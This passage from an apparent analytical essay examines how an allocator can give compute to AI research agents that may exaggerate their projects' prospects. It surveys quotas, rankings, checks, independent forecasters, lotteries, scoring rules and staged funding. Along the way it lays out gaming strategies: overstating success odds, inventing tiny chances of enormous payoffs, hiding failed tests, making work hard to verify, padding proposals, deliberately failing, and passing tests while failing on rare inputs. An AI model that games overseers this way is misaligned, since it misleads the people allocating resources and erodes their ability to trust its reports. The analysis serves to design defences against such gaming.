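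The allocator could record the debts and reward the agent only when its total return reaches a new high, as hedge funds often do with their managers. But after ten failures in a row, the agent owes 30 and needs more than four successes before it earns anything. It may then stop trying, even if it was only unlucky.

*Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (Chassang, 2011) describes a contract that approximates the ideal one without ever charging the agent. It adjusts both the agent's pay and the share of the investor's money that the agent manages. The share shrinks after poor results, which limits the losses the agent can't repay. It grows again when the agent's advice improves, so an agent that has been unlucky still has a reason to work.

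Over many periods, this gives the investor and the agent nearly the same incentives and returns as the contract with penalties. The investor doesn't need to know the agent's skill or how returns behave, and the guarantee holds even if the pattern of returns keeps changing. *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material* (Chassang, 2013) extends the method to other contracts with large penalties and covers agents that aren't fully rational.

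This is the strongest positive result for agents that own nothing, but it only partly applies to research. An investor can use market prices to calculate what an agent's advice would have earned on money the agent wasn't allowed to manage, but an allocator has no similar way to calculate what would have come of a project that it refused or gave too little compute.

The guarantee also takes time to become useful. The allocator's shortfall per period shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N periods, so the total still grows with √N. In the worst case, an agent that handles 100 projects under one identity can therefore cause about 10 times the total shortfall of an agent that handles one project. If it could use a new identity for every project, it could cause 100 times the shortfall of a single project.

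## Allotting compute without payments

An allocator may be unable to charge an agent or offer a reward the agent cares about. It can still limit how many favorable reports it accepts, check some of them, ask a different system for the forecast, or give out some compute without reading any forecasts.

### Four strong claims among twenty proposals

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) begins with two people voting on a single decision. Each may care a little or a lot about the result, and if a vote counts for more when the voter claims to care a lot, both will always claim to. But if they vote on two such decisions and each can make that claim only once, each does best to make it about the decision that matters more to them.

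The same limit can apply to research proposals. Suppose an agent submits 20 at once. Each is either strong, with a 0.50 chance of success, or weak, with a 0.10 chance, and on average one in five is strong. As before, a success is worth 100 and the compute for each project costs 30, so the allocator expects to gain 20 from a strong project and lose 20 on a weak one. The agent knows which ones are strong. It gets a private benefit of 0.04 from each funded project and a further 0.01 from each success.

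If the allocator funds every project the agent calls strong, the agent gains 0.041 from each weak project it mislabels, so it calls all 20 strong and the allocator loses 240 on average. Suppose instead that the agent may call only four of them strong. A funded strong project is worth 0.045 to the agent and a weak one 0.041, so the agent loses 0.004 whenever it names a weak project in place of a strong one, and it therefore names the strong ones first. The private benefit doesn't affect this choice, because the agent collects 0.04 from each of the four projects whichever ones it picks. Unlike a charge, the limit works even if the allocator doesn't know how large that benefit is.

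The 0.004 comes entirely from the agent's small interest in success. An agent with no such interest wouldn't care which four projects it named, so any other preference could decide its choice. For example, if one weak project came with a larger budget, worth 0.05 to the agent instead of 0.04, the agent would name it first. The allocator should therefore ration claims among projects with similar budgets.

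A batch of 20 will often contain more or fewer than four strong projects. The agent has to leave some out when there are more, and it uses its spare claims on weak projects when there are fewer. On average it mislabels 1.4 of the 20 projects, or 7%. The allocator gains 52 per batch, compared with 80 if it could read the agent's beliefs. With 200 projects and 40 claims, the agent mislabels 2.3% of them, and the allocator gets 89% of the possible return.

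*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) proves a general limit on these errors. With one agent, two labels and K proposals, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most 1/(2√K), which is 11% for 20 proposals and 3.5% for 200. The error for any given batch depends on how far its mix of projects is from the quota, and no scheme without payments can guarantee a smaller error.

More labels make the errors worse. Suppose an agent has two poor projects, one fair and one good, but must use each of the labels "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" once. It could do this with one lie, by calling a poor project excellent. An agent that cares most about funding its better projects will instead call the good project excellent, the fair one good and a poor one fair, which takes three lies. With three labels and 200 proposals, the limit on the expected error rises from 3.5% to 10%.

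### When the quota is wrong

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of lies approaches zero as the number of linked decisions grows. In a 2022 comment on their paper, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel loosened one of its bounds, but the result still holds. The result requires the decisions to be independent and the allocator to know how common each kind of project is.

Suppose all 20 proposals depend on one idea, so that either all of them are strong or none is. If the chance that they are strong is still one in five, the agent uses its four claims either way, and the allocator loses 48 per batch on average. Submitting more proposals of this kind doesn't help. More proposals also don't make up for a wrong estimate of the share of strong projects. If only one project in ten is strong but the agent may call one in five strong, over many proposals half the funded projects are weak and the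 allocator's gain falls to zero.

An agent that can write proposals easily may also submit empty ones so that it can call more of the others strong. If the allocator lets it call 20% of its proposals strong, adding 20 empty proposals to its original 20 raises its limit from four to eight. A fixed monthly limit prevents this, provided that the operator can't get around it by starting more copies of the agent.

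Where the conditions hold, quotas can replace payments as the number of decisions grows. Ball and Kattwinkel show that an allocator can then use quotas to carry out exactly those decision rules that it could carry out with payments on a single decision.

### Ranking projects and dividing a budget

The allocator can also ask the agent to rank its proposals from best to worst, with the budget for each rank fixed in advance. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) studies a principal who doesn't know how the agent's interests differ from its own. If both would rather give more to better projects, every such agent ranks them honestly, however much it wants funding in general. Frankel proves that ranking gives the principal the best possible result against the worst agent it might face. A looser rule might work better with a well-behaved agent, but an agent with extreme preferences would use the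 extra freedom the same way regardless of how good its projects were.

In Frankel's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ideal budget equals the quality, and the loss grows with the square of the error. With four projects, the principal assigns budgets of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in order of rank, and gains 60% of what they would gain from knowing every project's quality. With 20 projects, they gain 90%.

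If the principal knows that the agent's preferred budget for every project is too high by the same amount, the principal can do better by fixing only the total and letting the agent divide it. The agent can't increase every budget at once, so it divides the total as the principal would. This doesn't work if the agent prefers a few huge projects or likes to spread compute evenly.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) gives a different argument for quotas. It considers a decision maker who is unsure what information an adviser has, and proves that the best quota minimizes worst-case regret, or shortfall from a benchmark, among all decision rules.

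These schemes work less well when proposals arrive one at a time. An example adapted from Frankel has two projects and one claim. Each project is equally likely to be poor, middling or good. Funding it is worth −10, −9 or 10 to the principal, and −10, 9 or 10 to the agent. Both rank the three qualities in the same order, so they agree on which project to fund when they can see both. But they disagree if a middling project comes first. The next project is worth −3 on average to the principal, who would rather save the claim than lose 9 now. It is worth 3 on average to the agent, which would rather use the claim now and gain 9. An allocator can avoid this conflict by deciding on proposals in batches, though this adds some delay.

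Quotas and rankings use only the order of an agent's reports, not their level. This makes them unusually resistant to honest overconfidence, since an agent that overestimates every project by 0.30 still ranks them correctly. They can't help if the agent can't tell good projects from bad, as was nearly the case in Kaddour and colleagues' code reviews. Ignoring the level also prevents comparisons between agents. If one agent has ten strong projects and another has none, a quota of four per agent still funds four projects from each.

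### Checking before funding

An allocator that can investigate a claim doesn't need many proposals from the same agent. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a principal with one prize to give, such as a research grant. Every agent wants the prize, and each privately knows how much the principal would gain by giving it to them. The principal can't use payments. It can find out what an agent knows, but each check reduces its own payoff.

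The best rule usually names a *favored agent* and a threshold in advance. Each agent's net claim is the value it claims minus the cost of checking it. If no agent other than the favored one has a net claim above the threshold, the favored agent gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent with the highest net claim, who may be the favored agent, and gives it the prize if its claim is true.

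Suppose agents A, B and C compete for compute that costs 30. Each agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a success is worth 100, and a check costs 8. The agents look alike in advance, so the allocator can favor any of them, and it picks A. It funds A without a check unless B or C claims a chance of success above 0.40.

Checking is worthwhile above 0.40, when B's project is worth more than 40. Without a check, A's project is worth 50 on average, before deducting the compute it uses. If B's project is worth exactly 40, choosing the better of the two would bring 58 on average, but the check would use up 8 of that, so the allocator is indifferent. For example, if A claims 0.45 and B claims 0.55, the allocator checks B. If A claims 0.70, it checks A.

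An agent can't win by lying under this rule. When B and C make low claims, A gets the compute whatever it reports. Otherwise, the allocator checks the winner's claim, so a false one fails.

If a check reduces the return by only 2, the same calculation gives a threshold of 18 after that deduction. This is less than the 30 that the compute could return elsewhere, so the allocator favors no agent. It keeps the compute unless an agent claims more than 0.32, and then it checks the highest claim. With three agents, the average net returns are as follows.

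| Rule | Average net return |
|---|---|
| Fund one of the three at random | 20.0 |
| Favor A, with checks that cost 8 | 37.6 |
| Keep the compute unless a claim is above 0.38, with checks that cost 8 | 37.5 |
| Keep the compute unless a claim is above 0.32, with checks that cost 2 | 43.3 |
| Read every agent's belief for free | 45.2 |

Most of the gain comes from checking the highest claim. Favoring A adds only about 0.1 here, and an allocator might give that up to treat the agents equally.

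For an AI agent, a check could mean reading its logs, looking for dead ends that the proposal leaves out, or repeating its first test. The allocator only needs to learn what the agent knew, so it doesn't have to wait for the project's outcome. Checking also helps when an agent is sincerely overconfident, because the allocator can draw its own conclusion from the evidence. However, the allocator can't use information it can't verify, such as a hunch based on experience with similar problems, and it ignores A's information completely when the claims of B and C are low.

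The rule depends heavily on accurate checks because the only penalty for lying is not getting the prize. An agent with a 0.20 chance gets nothing whether it reports honestly or is caught claiming 0.99, so lying becomes worthwhile if checks miss even one false claim in ten. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a rule close to theirs is still nearly optimal when checks are nearly perfect, but if checks reveal nothing, the principal can only choose the agent with the best average. A modest additional penalty would reduce the need for checks. If that penalty equals the prize's value to the agent, the principal needs to check only half as often.

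Other things being equal, the principal favors the agent whose work is hardest to check, so an agent could benefit from making its work hard to verify. An allocator could counter this by refusing proposals that lack complete logs and code it can rerun.

### A forecaster that doesn't want the compute

Using different systems to propose a project and forecast its result can remove the private benefit altogether. Oesterheld and Conitzer have one expert do both, but Oesterheld has also proposed using two systems. The first recommends a project, which the decision maker always accepts, and earns a share of the value produced. The second then predicts the result and earns only a proper score. Its prediction comes too late to influence the choice. The scheme works even if the two systems have different information.

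An allocator that has nothing to offer the proposer could still reward the forecaster, for instance through training. But it would want the forecast before deciding what to fund, so the forecaster could influence which projects are funded and therefore produce outcomes to score. The share sale described earlier, opened at the funding threshold, can solve this without random funding. Unlike a proposer, the forecaster gains nothing from the compute, so the allocator doesn't need to set a minimum purchase.

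Even a neutral forecaster needs a reason to collect evidence. Gerding, Larson and Jennings, in *Eliciting Expert Advice in Service-Oriented Computing*, consider a customer who must choose a provider for a task and asks outside experts how reliable the providers are. The experts don't benefit from any particular choice, but collecting observations costs them money. In one example, the first expert has seen provider A succeed in 15 of 20 tasks and provider B fail in the one task the expert observed. The second has seen B succeed in 80 of 85 tasks and knows nothing about A. Their combined reports give A a success rate of 75% and B a rate of 93%, so the customer should choose B if both charge the same.

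If the customer pays both experts the same amount when the task succeeds, after deducting the provider's fee, the experts do best to report honestly. But an expert that has made no observations earns as much as one that has made a hundred. Gerding and colleagues therefore try paying each expert for how much its report improves the combined forecast. This rewards useful information but can give experts a reason to influence the customer's choice. When the customer picks B, the first expert earns almost nothing, because most of what it knows is about A. Gerding and colleagues find that combining several payment methods can reduce this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

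The proposer may also know things that the forecaster doesn't. Suppose half of all projects have a 0.50 chance of success and half have a 0.10 chance, and only the proposers can tell which are which. An honest forecaster will report 0.30 for every project, which doesn't help an allocator with a threshold of 0.30 choose between them. The proposer should therefore hand over its evidence. It can still gain by leaving out a failed test or writing a persuasive proposal, so the forecaster needs the full logs, not just the proposer's summary.

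The easiest forecaster to obtain is often another copy of the proposing model, but two copies aren't as independent as two human reviewers might be. They learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy's forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging two forecasts would reduce this to 0.07 if the errors were independent, but only to 0.097 if their correlation were 0.9.

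A copy may also share the proposer's motives. If training gave a model the habit of making reports that win budgets, a copy will have the same habit, even if it is instructed to act only as a forecaster. A different model, trained separately on a proper score, is safer in this respect but may still be overconfident, as models reviewing other companies' code were in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The allocator could test for favoritism by having the forecaster assess proposals from several models and comparing its average error for each.

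### Lotteries and exploration quotas

An allocator can also set aside a fixed share of its compute for projects it chooses without looking at reported confidence. An *exploration quota* might reserve 10% for untried methods, or for a random draw among all proposals. Overstating a project's chances doesn't help an agent get this reserved compute.

The drawback of a random draw is that the allocator uses none of what the agents know. The draw loses 12 per project when one project in five is strong, as in the batches of 20, but gains 20 per project when beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Agents can also manipulate a draw by submitting more entries. An operator with 99 of the 100 proposals will win 99% of the time, so the allocator has to limit entries per operator, not just per agent.

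Some research funders use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove unsuitable proposals before the draw. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants since 2013. In Germany, the Volkswagen Foundation has drawn some winners by lot in its "Experiment!" program, alongside those chosen by a jury. These programs show that lotteries can work for human applicants, who can write only so many proposals, but we can infer little from them about how a lottery would work with software that can write thousands.

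A screening stage brings back some of the incentive to exaggerate, but the lottery makes passing it less valuable. If one in five eligible proposals wins, passing is worth 0.008 to an agent that values funding at 0.04. With a Brier score of weight 1 for every proposal, agents up to 0.09 below the bar would lie, compared with 0.20 when passing guarantees funding. Without a score or a check, every agent below the bar would lie.

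A lottery can even be part of the best way to use the agents' claims. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a principal who can impose only a limited penalty on the winner of a prize for a false claim. With many agents, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist.

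Reserving some places on the shortlist for weaker agents removes their incentive to lie. Suppose 20 of 100 agents have strong projects and 80 have weak ones, with the same chances of success as before. The allocator learns after the project whether the winner's claim was false, and can bar a liar from later rounds. Being barred takes away 90% of the prize's value, so an agent who wins by lying keeps only 10%. To make honesty as attractive, the allocator must shortlist 10% of the agents who admit their projects are weak. With 20 strong projects and 8 weak ones on the list, the allocator gains 8.6 on average. If it left out all the weak projects, their agents would lie to get on the list, and it would lose 12 on average.

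Random funding can also help an allocator estimate how many strong claims to allow, but the losses are large. Suppose the allocator knows that strong projects succeed half the time and weak ones a tenth of the time, but not how common each kind is. If one in five is strong, funding 100 projects at random would lose 1,200 units on average and give an estimate of the share of strong projects with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If a check that distinguishes strong projects from weak ones uses 2 units, checking 100 random proposals would use 200 units and reduce the standard error to 4 points.

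## Rare successes

The 100 random trials in the last example were informative because strong projects succeeded half the time. When only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the allocator learns much less from each result, and a scoring rule needs a much larger weight to keep reports honest.

In the long shot introduced earlier, the compute costs 30 and a success is worth 3,000, so the funding threshold is 0.01. Funding is again worth 0.04 to the agent. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.001 has to exaggerate tenfold to get the compute. The table compares this lie with two others. The last two columns give the weight each score needs to deter the lie, as a multiple of the private benefit.

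| Belief and claim | Loss in Brier score | Loss in logarithmic score | Brier weight needed | Logarithmic weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, claims 0.30 | 0.0729 | 0.247 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.01, claims 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 625 | 40 |
| 0.001, claims 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 | 12,300 | 148 |

If an agent's private benefit is 0.04, the allocator would have to multiply the Brier score by 494, or the logarithmic score by 5.9, to deter an agent with a 0.001 chance of success from claiming 0.01. Without a multiplier, even an agent that was certain to fail would claim 0.01 under either score.

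### Why the logarithmic score does better

The Brier penalty depends on the difference between two probabilities, while the logarithmic penalty depends largely on their ratio. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that, as a result, a forecast of zero for a rare event has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event that happens one time in ten. A forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better Brier score than one who gives it a 25% chance.

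Ranking forecasters by Brier score would bias an allocator against long shots. If a project's true chance of success is 0.01, a forecaster that reports 0 loses an expected 0.0001 relative to an honest report, and one that reports 0.03 loses 0.0004. The allocator would therefore give more influence to the forecaster that dismissed every long shot.

The repairs from earlier sections also need much more precision under the Brier score than under the logarithmic score. If the allocator deducts the private benefit and uses a weight of 1, the deduction must be accurate to within 0.2% to deter the long-shot lie under the Brier score, but only to within 17% under the logarithmic score. Lovén and Tarkoma's higher bar would be 0.21 under the Brier score and about 0.067 under the logarithmic score, and either would sort agents perfectly if the benefit were exactly 0.04. If the benefit were 0.045, even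 an agent certain to fail would gain by claiming 0.21 under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, such an agent would not gain by meeting the bar until the benefit reached 0.07.

The drawback of the logarithmic score is its infinite penalty for an agent that reports 0 and then succeeds. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) answers this common criticism by noting that nobody should give zero probability to something possible. It cites Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. After 300 failures in a row, the estimate is still 1/302. The allocator can also refuse to accept reports below 0.001, which limits the loss to 6.9 times the weight. The allocator loses little information that it would use, because it wouldn't fund projects with such low chances anyway.

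Honest agents face large penalties too. Suppose an agent honestly reports 0.01, gets the compute and succeeds. At the weights needed to deter the lie, its score is lower than if it had failed, by 27 under the logarithmic rule and by 484 under the Brier rule. An agent that could influence the result would therefore do better to fail on purpose, unless success brought it a reward larger than the difference.

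### How many failures it takes

The logarithmic loss also measures how quickly outcomes reveal a lie. Each outcome changes the odds between two claims, and the average change in the logarithm of those odds equals the loss in the table. The average number of outcomes needed to favor the true claim by 20 to 1 is therefore

ln 20 / (loss in logarithmic score)

Detecting an exaggerated claim takes 12 outcomes when the true probability is 0.03 and the agent claims 0.30, 121 when it is 0.01 and the agent claims 0.05, and 445 when it is 0.001 and the agent claims 0.01. Smaller exaggerations take longer to detect. It would take about 1,940 outcomes for an agent that believes 0.005 and claims 0.01, compared with 49 for an agent that believes 0.15 and claims 0.30.

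Any particular run may be misleading. If an agent claims 0.01 and its true chance is 0.001, each failure raises the odds against its claim by only 0.9%. One success divides those odds by ten, canceling about 254 failures. Even 300 failures in a row don't prove much, since an agent whose true chance is 0.01 would still have a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

For comparison, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated sample sizes for a benchmark that tests AI forecasters against prediction-market prices. A forecaster's edge is how far its average squared error is below the market's. They assume independent questions with even odds, and forecasts that typically differ from the market price by 0.15.

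| True edge over the market | Questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

When a project's true chance of success is 0.001, reporting it honestly improves the expected score by only 0.000081 over falsely reporting 0.01. With the paper's assumptions, detecting the false report would take about 21 million projects. That estimate is far too high because scores vary much less when nearly every project fails. An exact calculation gives 473 projects for a test that rejects a claim of 0.01 at most 5% of the time when it is true, and at least 80% of the time when the true chance is 0.001.

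Testing the agent's claims takes 473 projects, not many more than the number of questions Foresight Arena needs to detect an edge of 0.02. But the benchmark only requires waiting for questions to resolve, whereas the allocator has to give compute to every project. If the claims were false, the projects would use 14,190 units of compute and return 1,419 on average. The net loss of 12,771 units is more than the value of four successes, and the test would cover only one agent.

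Serafini and colleagues found that even 10,000 outcomes may be too few to tell a correct forecast of 0.1% from a forecast of 0.033%. They stated a preference only if the data clearly showed that one forecast had the better expected score. They identified the correct forecast 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the logarithmic score. In nearly all other cases, they reached no verdict. Their test is stricter than a choice between two fixed claims because it allows the true rate to be any value.

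*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes favors forecasters who exaggerate the chance of extremes. If an allocator judged agents only on the projects that became breakthroughs, an agent that reported 0.99 for every project would look best. Proper scores that give extra weight to extremes avoid this problem because they also penalize false alarms.

### Fees, prizes and shares

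The fee-and-prize contract works much better for long shots than an accuracy score. With a prize of R, the fee is now 0.04 + 0.01R. The table shows which agents accept the contract if the allocator has underestimated the private benefit by 0.01, and which accept if the estimate is correct but the agent is as risk-averse as the analyst in Liu and Saona's example (θ = 2.3).

| Prize | Fee | Lowest belief accepted if the benefit is really 0.05 | Lowest belief accepted by a risk-averse agent |
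|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.0099 | 0.90 |

A prize of 10 would be enough for a risk-neutral agent, even though the Brier score needed a weight of 494. But large prizes deter risk-averse agents with good projects, and small prizes don't protect the allocator when it misjudges the benefit.

The payments are also very uneven. An agent with a 0.02 chance of success, twice the threshold, expects to gain 0.10 from a contract with a prize of 10, but the standard deviation is 1.4. It has a 5% chance of going 148 projects without a success, after which it would have paid about 21 in fees. In the ordinary example, an agent with twice the threshold chance has less than a 5% chance of failing four times in a row.

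An agent with limited assets is proportionally no worse protected against mistakes than before. If it can lose at most 0.07, the allocator can offer a prize of 3. Underestimating the benefit by 0.01 then lowers the cutoff by a third, from 0.01 to 0.0067. In the ordinary example, the same stake and the same mistake also lowered the cutoff by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20.

Mistakes in judging success matter much more when successes are rare. Suppose the allocator's evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of failed projects. With a threshold of 0.30, this hardly changes who accepts the contract. With a threshold of 0.01, an agent with no chance of real success still wins the prize 1% of the time, so its expected winnings cover the fee. Among projects with a true chance of 0.01, about half the accepted successes would be false. An allocator that funds long shots therefore needs an evaluator with a false acceptance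 rate far below 1%, such as a program that checks formal proofs.

Outcome shares have similar strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an agent buys shares at 0.01 each, and each pays 1 if the project succeeds. A project with no chance of success becomes unattractive to the agent only if it has to buy more than four shares. With 10 shares, projects are unattractive when their probability of success is below 0.006, and with 40 shares this cutoff rises to 0.009.

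When an expert chooses between projects with different possible returns, its shares have to yield an amount proportional to the return. Suppose one project has a 0.02 chance of returning 3,000 and another has a 0.40 chance of returning 100. The first is worth 60 on average and the second 40, but an expert whose shares yield a fixed amount for any success would recommend the second. A 1% share of the return corrects this for a risk-neutral expert. A risk-averse expert with a θ of 2.3 would still recommend the second project, because it would value its share of the first as much as a sure 0.009 and its share of the second as much as a sure 0.19.

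### Fund managers who hide rare losses

Rare events can also hide a lack of skill for years. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show how a fund manager with no skill can imitate one who beats the return on safe bonds by 10% every year. The imitator buys the bonds and sells options, which bring in money now but require a large payment if the market makes an unlikely move. With the right options, he has at least a 1/1.1 (about 91%) chance of matching the skilled manager in any given year. Otherwise, the fund loses everything. His chance of matching the skilled manager for ten years in a row is about 39%.

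In the paper's example, the fund starts with $100 million, and the manager takes 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the gains above the safe return. Over ten years, the skilled manager earns over $80 million and the imitator expects to earn over $40 million. Paying the bonus only at the end doesn't help much. The imitator will probably have lost the fund by then, but if he hasn't, it will have grown to $352 million, so his expected bonus is still $43 million.

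A deposit that the manager loses if the fund collapses doesn't help either. Let X be the factor by which the skilled manager beats the safe return over the whole period, F the fees for doing so, and D the deposit. The skilled manager could invest the deposit himself and turn it into DX, so he accepts the contract only if

F > D(X − 1)

The imitator gets F with probability 1/X and otherwise loses D, so he accepts if

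F/X > D(1 − 1/X)

Multiplying the second condition by X gives the first, so any deposit that keeps out a risk-neutral imitator also keeps out the skilled manager. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, conclude that no payment scheme based only on returns can separate the two, and that investors need to see what managers hold and how they trade. It makes no difference to the investors whether the imitator is a fraud or sincerely believes in his own skill.

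The proof doesn't carry over directly to rare gains. A manager can buy the appearance of steady profits at fair odds in the options market, but an agent with poor ideas can't buy a scientific breakthrough in any market. If one agent's projects succeed 1% of the time and another's 0.1%, the first agent will win a prize for success ten times as often. The argument against deposits is also weaker, because a skilled agent may have no better use for its points. The argument would apply again if the deposit were compute the agent could use for its own research.

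But an allocator that looks only at records has a similar problem, because the records of these two agents are identical until one of them succeeds. After 100 projects, the better agent has a 37% chance of having no successes, and the worse one has a 90% chance.

Research can also have hidden rare losses like those in Foster and Young's example. An agent might write software that passes every test the allocator runs but fails badly on unusual inputs. If the allocator grants compute whenever the tests pass, the agent keeps receiving it until the rare failure occurs. As with hedge funds, the remedy is to inspect the method as well as the results.

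### Claims about the size of a payoff

The example assumes that everyone knows a success is worth 3,000, but research payoffs are hard to predict and vary enormously. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested key innovations on small models and found that together they explained less than a factor of 10. They estimate that other innovations in the literature add less than another factor of 10. Much of the remaining gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute.

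*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws on this work, credits the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with a huge gain. It estimates that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 gave perhaps a factor of 10. That figure is rough, because the author wrote the post quickly and disclaims expertise. These comparisons leave out failed ideas, and including them would make the gains look even more unequal. The comparisons suggest that a small trial could miss the most valuable ideas, because their advantage may appear only at scale.

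An agent can exploit this uncertainty. Suppose its project has a 0.001 chance of returning 3,000, for an expected return of 3. To reach the 30 it needs, it could claim an additional one-in-a-million chance of returning 27 million. Under the logarithmic score, this lie lowers its score by only 0.000001. Deterring the lie would take a weight of 40,000, and gathering 20-to-1 evidence against it would take about 3 million projects on average. The agent can make the lie even safer by claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of returning 27 billion, which makes the penalty a thousand times smaller.

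Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, if payoffs larger than those in the true forecast are conceivable, a forecaster can include them in a false forecast whose expected score is as close to the honest one as the forecaster likes.

Asking directly for the largest possible return doesn't work either. Suppose the return has some chance of reaching 27 million and otherwise can't exceed 3,000. The correct answer is then 27 million, however small that chance is. But the expected score for each answer changes gradually with the chance. If 27 million scores better when the chance is 1 and 3,000 scores better when it is 0, the scores must be equal somewhere in between. Below that point, the wrong answer, 3,000, scores at least as well. Brehmer and Strokorb show that the same problem affects standard measures of how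 quickly the chances of ever larger outcomes fall.

Averages are easier to score. If the allocator asks only for the expected return and penalizes the squared error, an agent that expects 3 but reports 30 adds 27², or 729, to its expected penalty, however it explains where the return will come from. But the penalties vary widely. An honest agent that reports 30 has a penalty of 900 if its project fails and about 8.8 million if it returns 3,000. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that scores can vary so much that practical samples are too small to compare forecasts, even when honesty is the best policy in theory.

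Shares in the return also make it unprofitable to invent a payoff. An agent that pays 0.30 for a 1% share of a project worth 3 on average expects to get back only 0.03. But the allocator has to be able to pay out on the share. If a project returned 27 million, the agent would be owed 270,000, which is 9,000 times the cost of the compute. A cap on payments would protect the allocator but also reduce the reward for finding the rare projects that are worth that much.

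### Judging many long shots together

An allocator with a large portfolio could judge many projects at once. If an agent claims a 0.01 chance of success for each of 1,000 independent projects, about 10 should succeed if the claim is accurate, but only about one if the true chance is 0.001. An allocator that required at least five successes would wrongly reject an honest agent 3% of the time and accept the dishonest one only 0.4% of the time.

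Pooling can also strengthen the penalty. The dishonest agent gains 40 from having all 1,000 projects funded, and separate Brier scores would raise its expected penalty by only 0.081 in total. Suppose the allocator instead penalizes the square of the difference between the predicted and actual numbers of successes. Predicting 10 successes when the true average is 1 then raises the expected penalty by 81, which is more than the agent gains by inflating every report. The agent still benefits from inflating some reports, and the best number is about 247, which gains it 9.9 and raises the expected penalty by 4.9. If the penalty had ten times the weight, the agent would inflate about 25.

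However, false reports can still add up to the correct total. Suppose the agent also has a project with a 0.10 chance of success. It could report 0.01 for that project and 0.01 for each of ten projects whose true chance is 0.001. The predicted total would be 0.11, which is correct, and the allocator would fund ten bad projects along with the good one. Scoring each project separately as well would barely discourage this, because the ten overstated reports together would raise the expected Brier score by only 0.00081, and the understated one would raise it by 0.0081.

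If the 1,000 projects belong to 1,000 different agents, the allocator has to decide how much of the total penalty to apply to each one. Suppose all but one of the agents inflate their reports. If the last one does too, it gains 0.04 and adds 0.16 to the total penalty. Applying the full penalty to every agent is enough to deter it, but honest agents are then penalized for other agents' lies. If the allocator divides the penalty equally, the agent's share rises by only 0.00016, so it will inflate its report.

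These calculations all treat the projects as independent. If the 1,000 projects are 100 versions of each of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, there is a 90% chance of no successes even when every claim of 0.01 is true.

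## Results that arrive years later

The calculations so far ignored when a penalty arrives. But it may take months to find out whether a new training method works, and some theoretical work proves useful only after years. Suppose an agent *discounts* by 10% a quarter, meaning that it gives a reward or penalty due next quarter 90% of the weight it would have now. A penalty due in three years, or twelve quarters, then has only 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 of its full weight, so it has to be about 3.5 times larger to deter the same lie.

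In the ordinary example, with a funding threshold of 0.30 and a private benefit of 0.04, an immediate Brier score deters agents from claiming 0.30 if their true confidence is more than 0.20 below the threshold. If the score arrives three years later, it deters nobody, because even an agent that is certain to fail loses only 0.09 × 0.28 = 0.025 by claiming 0.30 and gains 0.04 now.

Delay has the opposite effect on the fee-and-prize contract if the allocator collects the fee of 0.34 at once. A prize of 1 in three years is worth 0.28 to the agent today, so even an agent that is certain to succeed declines. Raising the prize to 3.54 restores the cutoff of 0.30, but only if the allocator knows the agent's discount rate. The cutoff falls to 0.16 if the true rate is 5% a quarter and rises to 0.60 if it is 15%.

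An agent may also discount later scores because it expects its operator to replace it. If it will certainly be gone in three years and doesn't care about a successor that inherits its record, no multiplier on scores that arrive after that will help. A fee collected in advance still affects it, but the fee is the same for good and bad projects, so the operator can't infer from the agent's acceptance whether it believes the project is good.

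A developer could instead train agents on old projects whose results are known. But a model may have read about the results during pretraining, so its forecasts of old projects could look much better than its forecasts of new ones.

### Paying in stages

Under *staged funding*, the allocator pays for a first stage, checks a milestone, and pays for the rest only if the project passes. Suppose the first stage costs 5 and ends after one quarter, the second costs 25, and a success after three years is worth 100. An agent believes it has a 0.50 chance of passing the milestone and, if it passes, a 0.30 chance of final success. Its overall chance is 0.15, so funding the whole project at once would lose 15 on average. In stages, the expected return is

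0.50 × (0.30 × 100 − 25) − 5 = −2.5

Staging avoids most of the loss because half the time the allocator doesn't have to provide compute for the second stage. The allocator should still refuse the project. The agent can change that decision by overstating either probability.

| What the agent overstates | Claim needed | Loss in Brier score | When the loss comes | Expected loss, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
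| Chance of passing the milestone | 1.00 instead of 0.50 | 0.25 | After one quarter | 0.225 |
| Chance of success after passing | 0.35 instead of 0.30 | 0.0025 | After three years, if it passes | 0.00035 |

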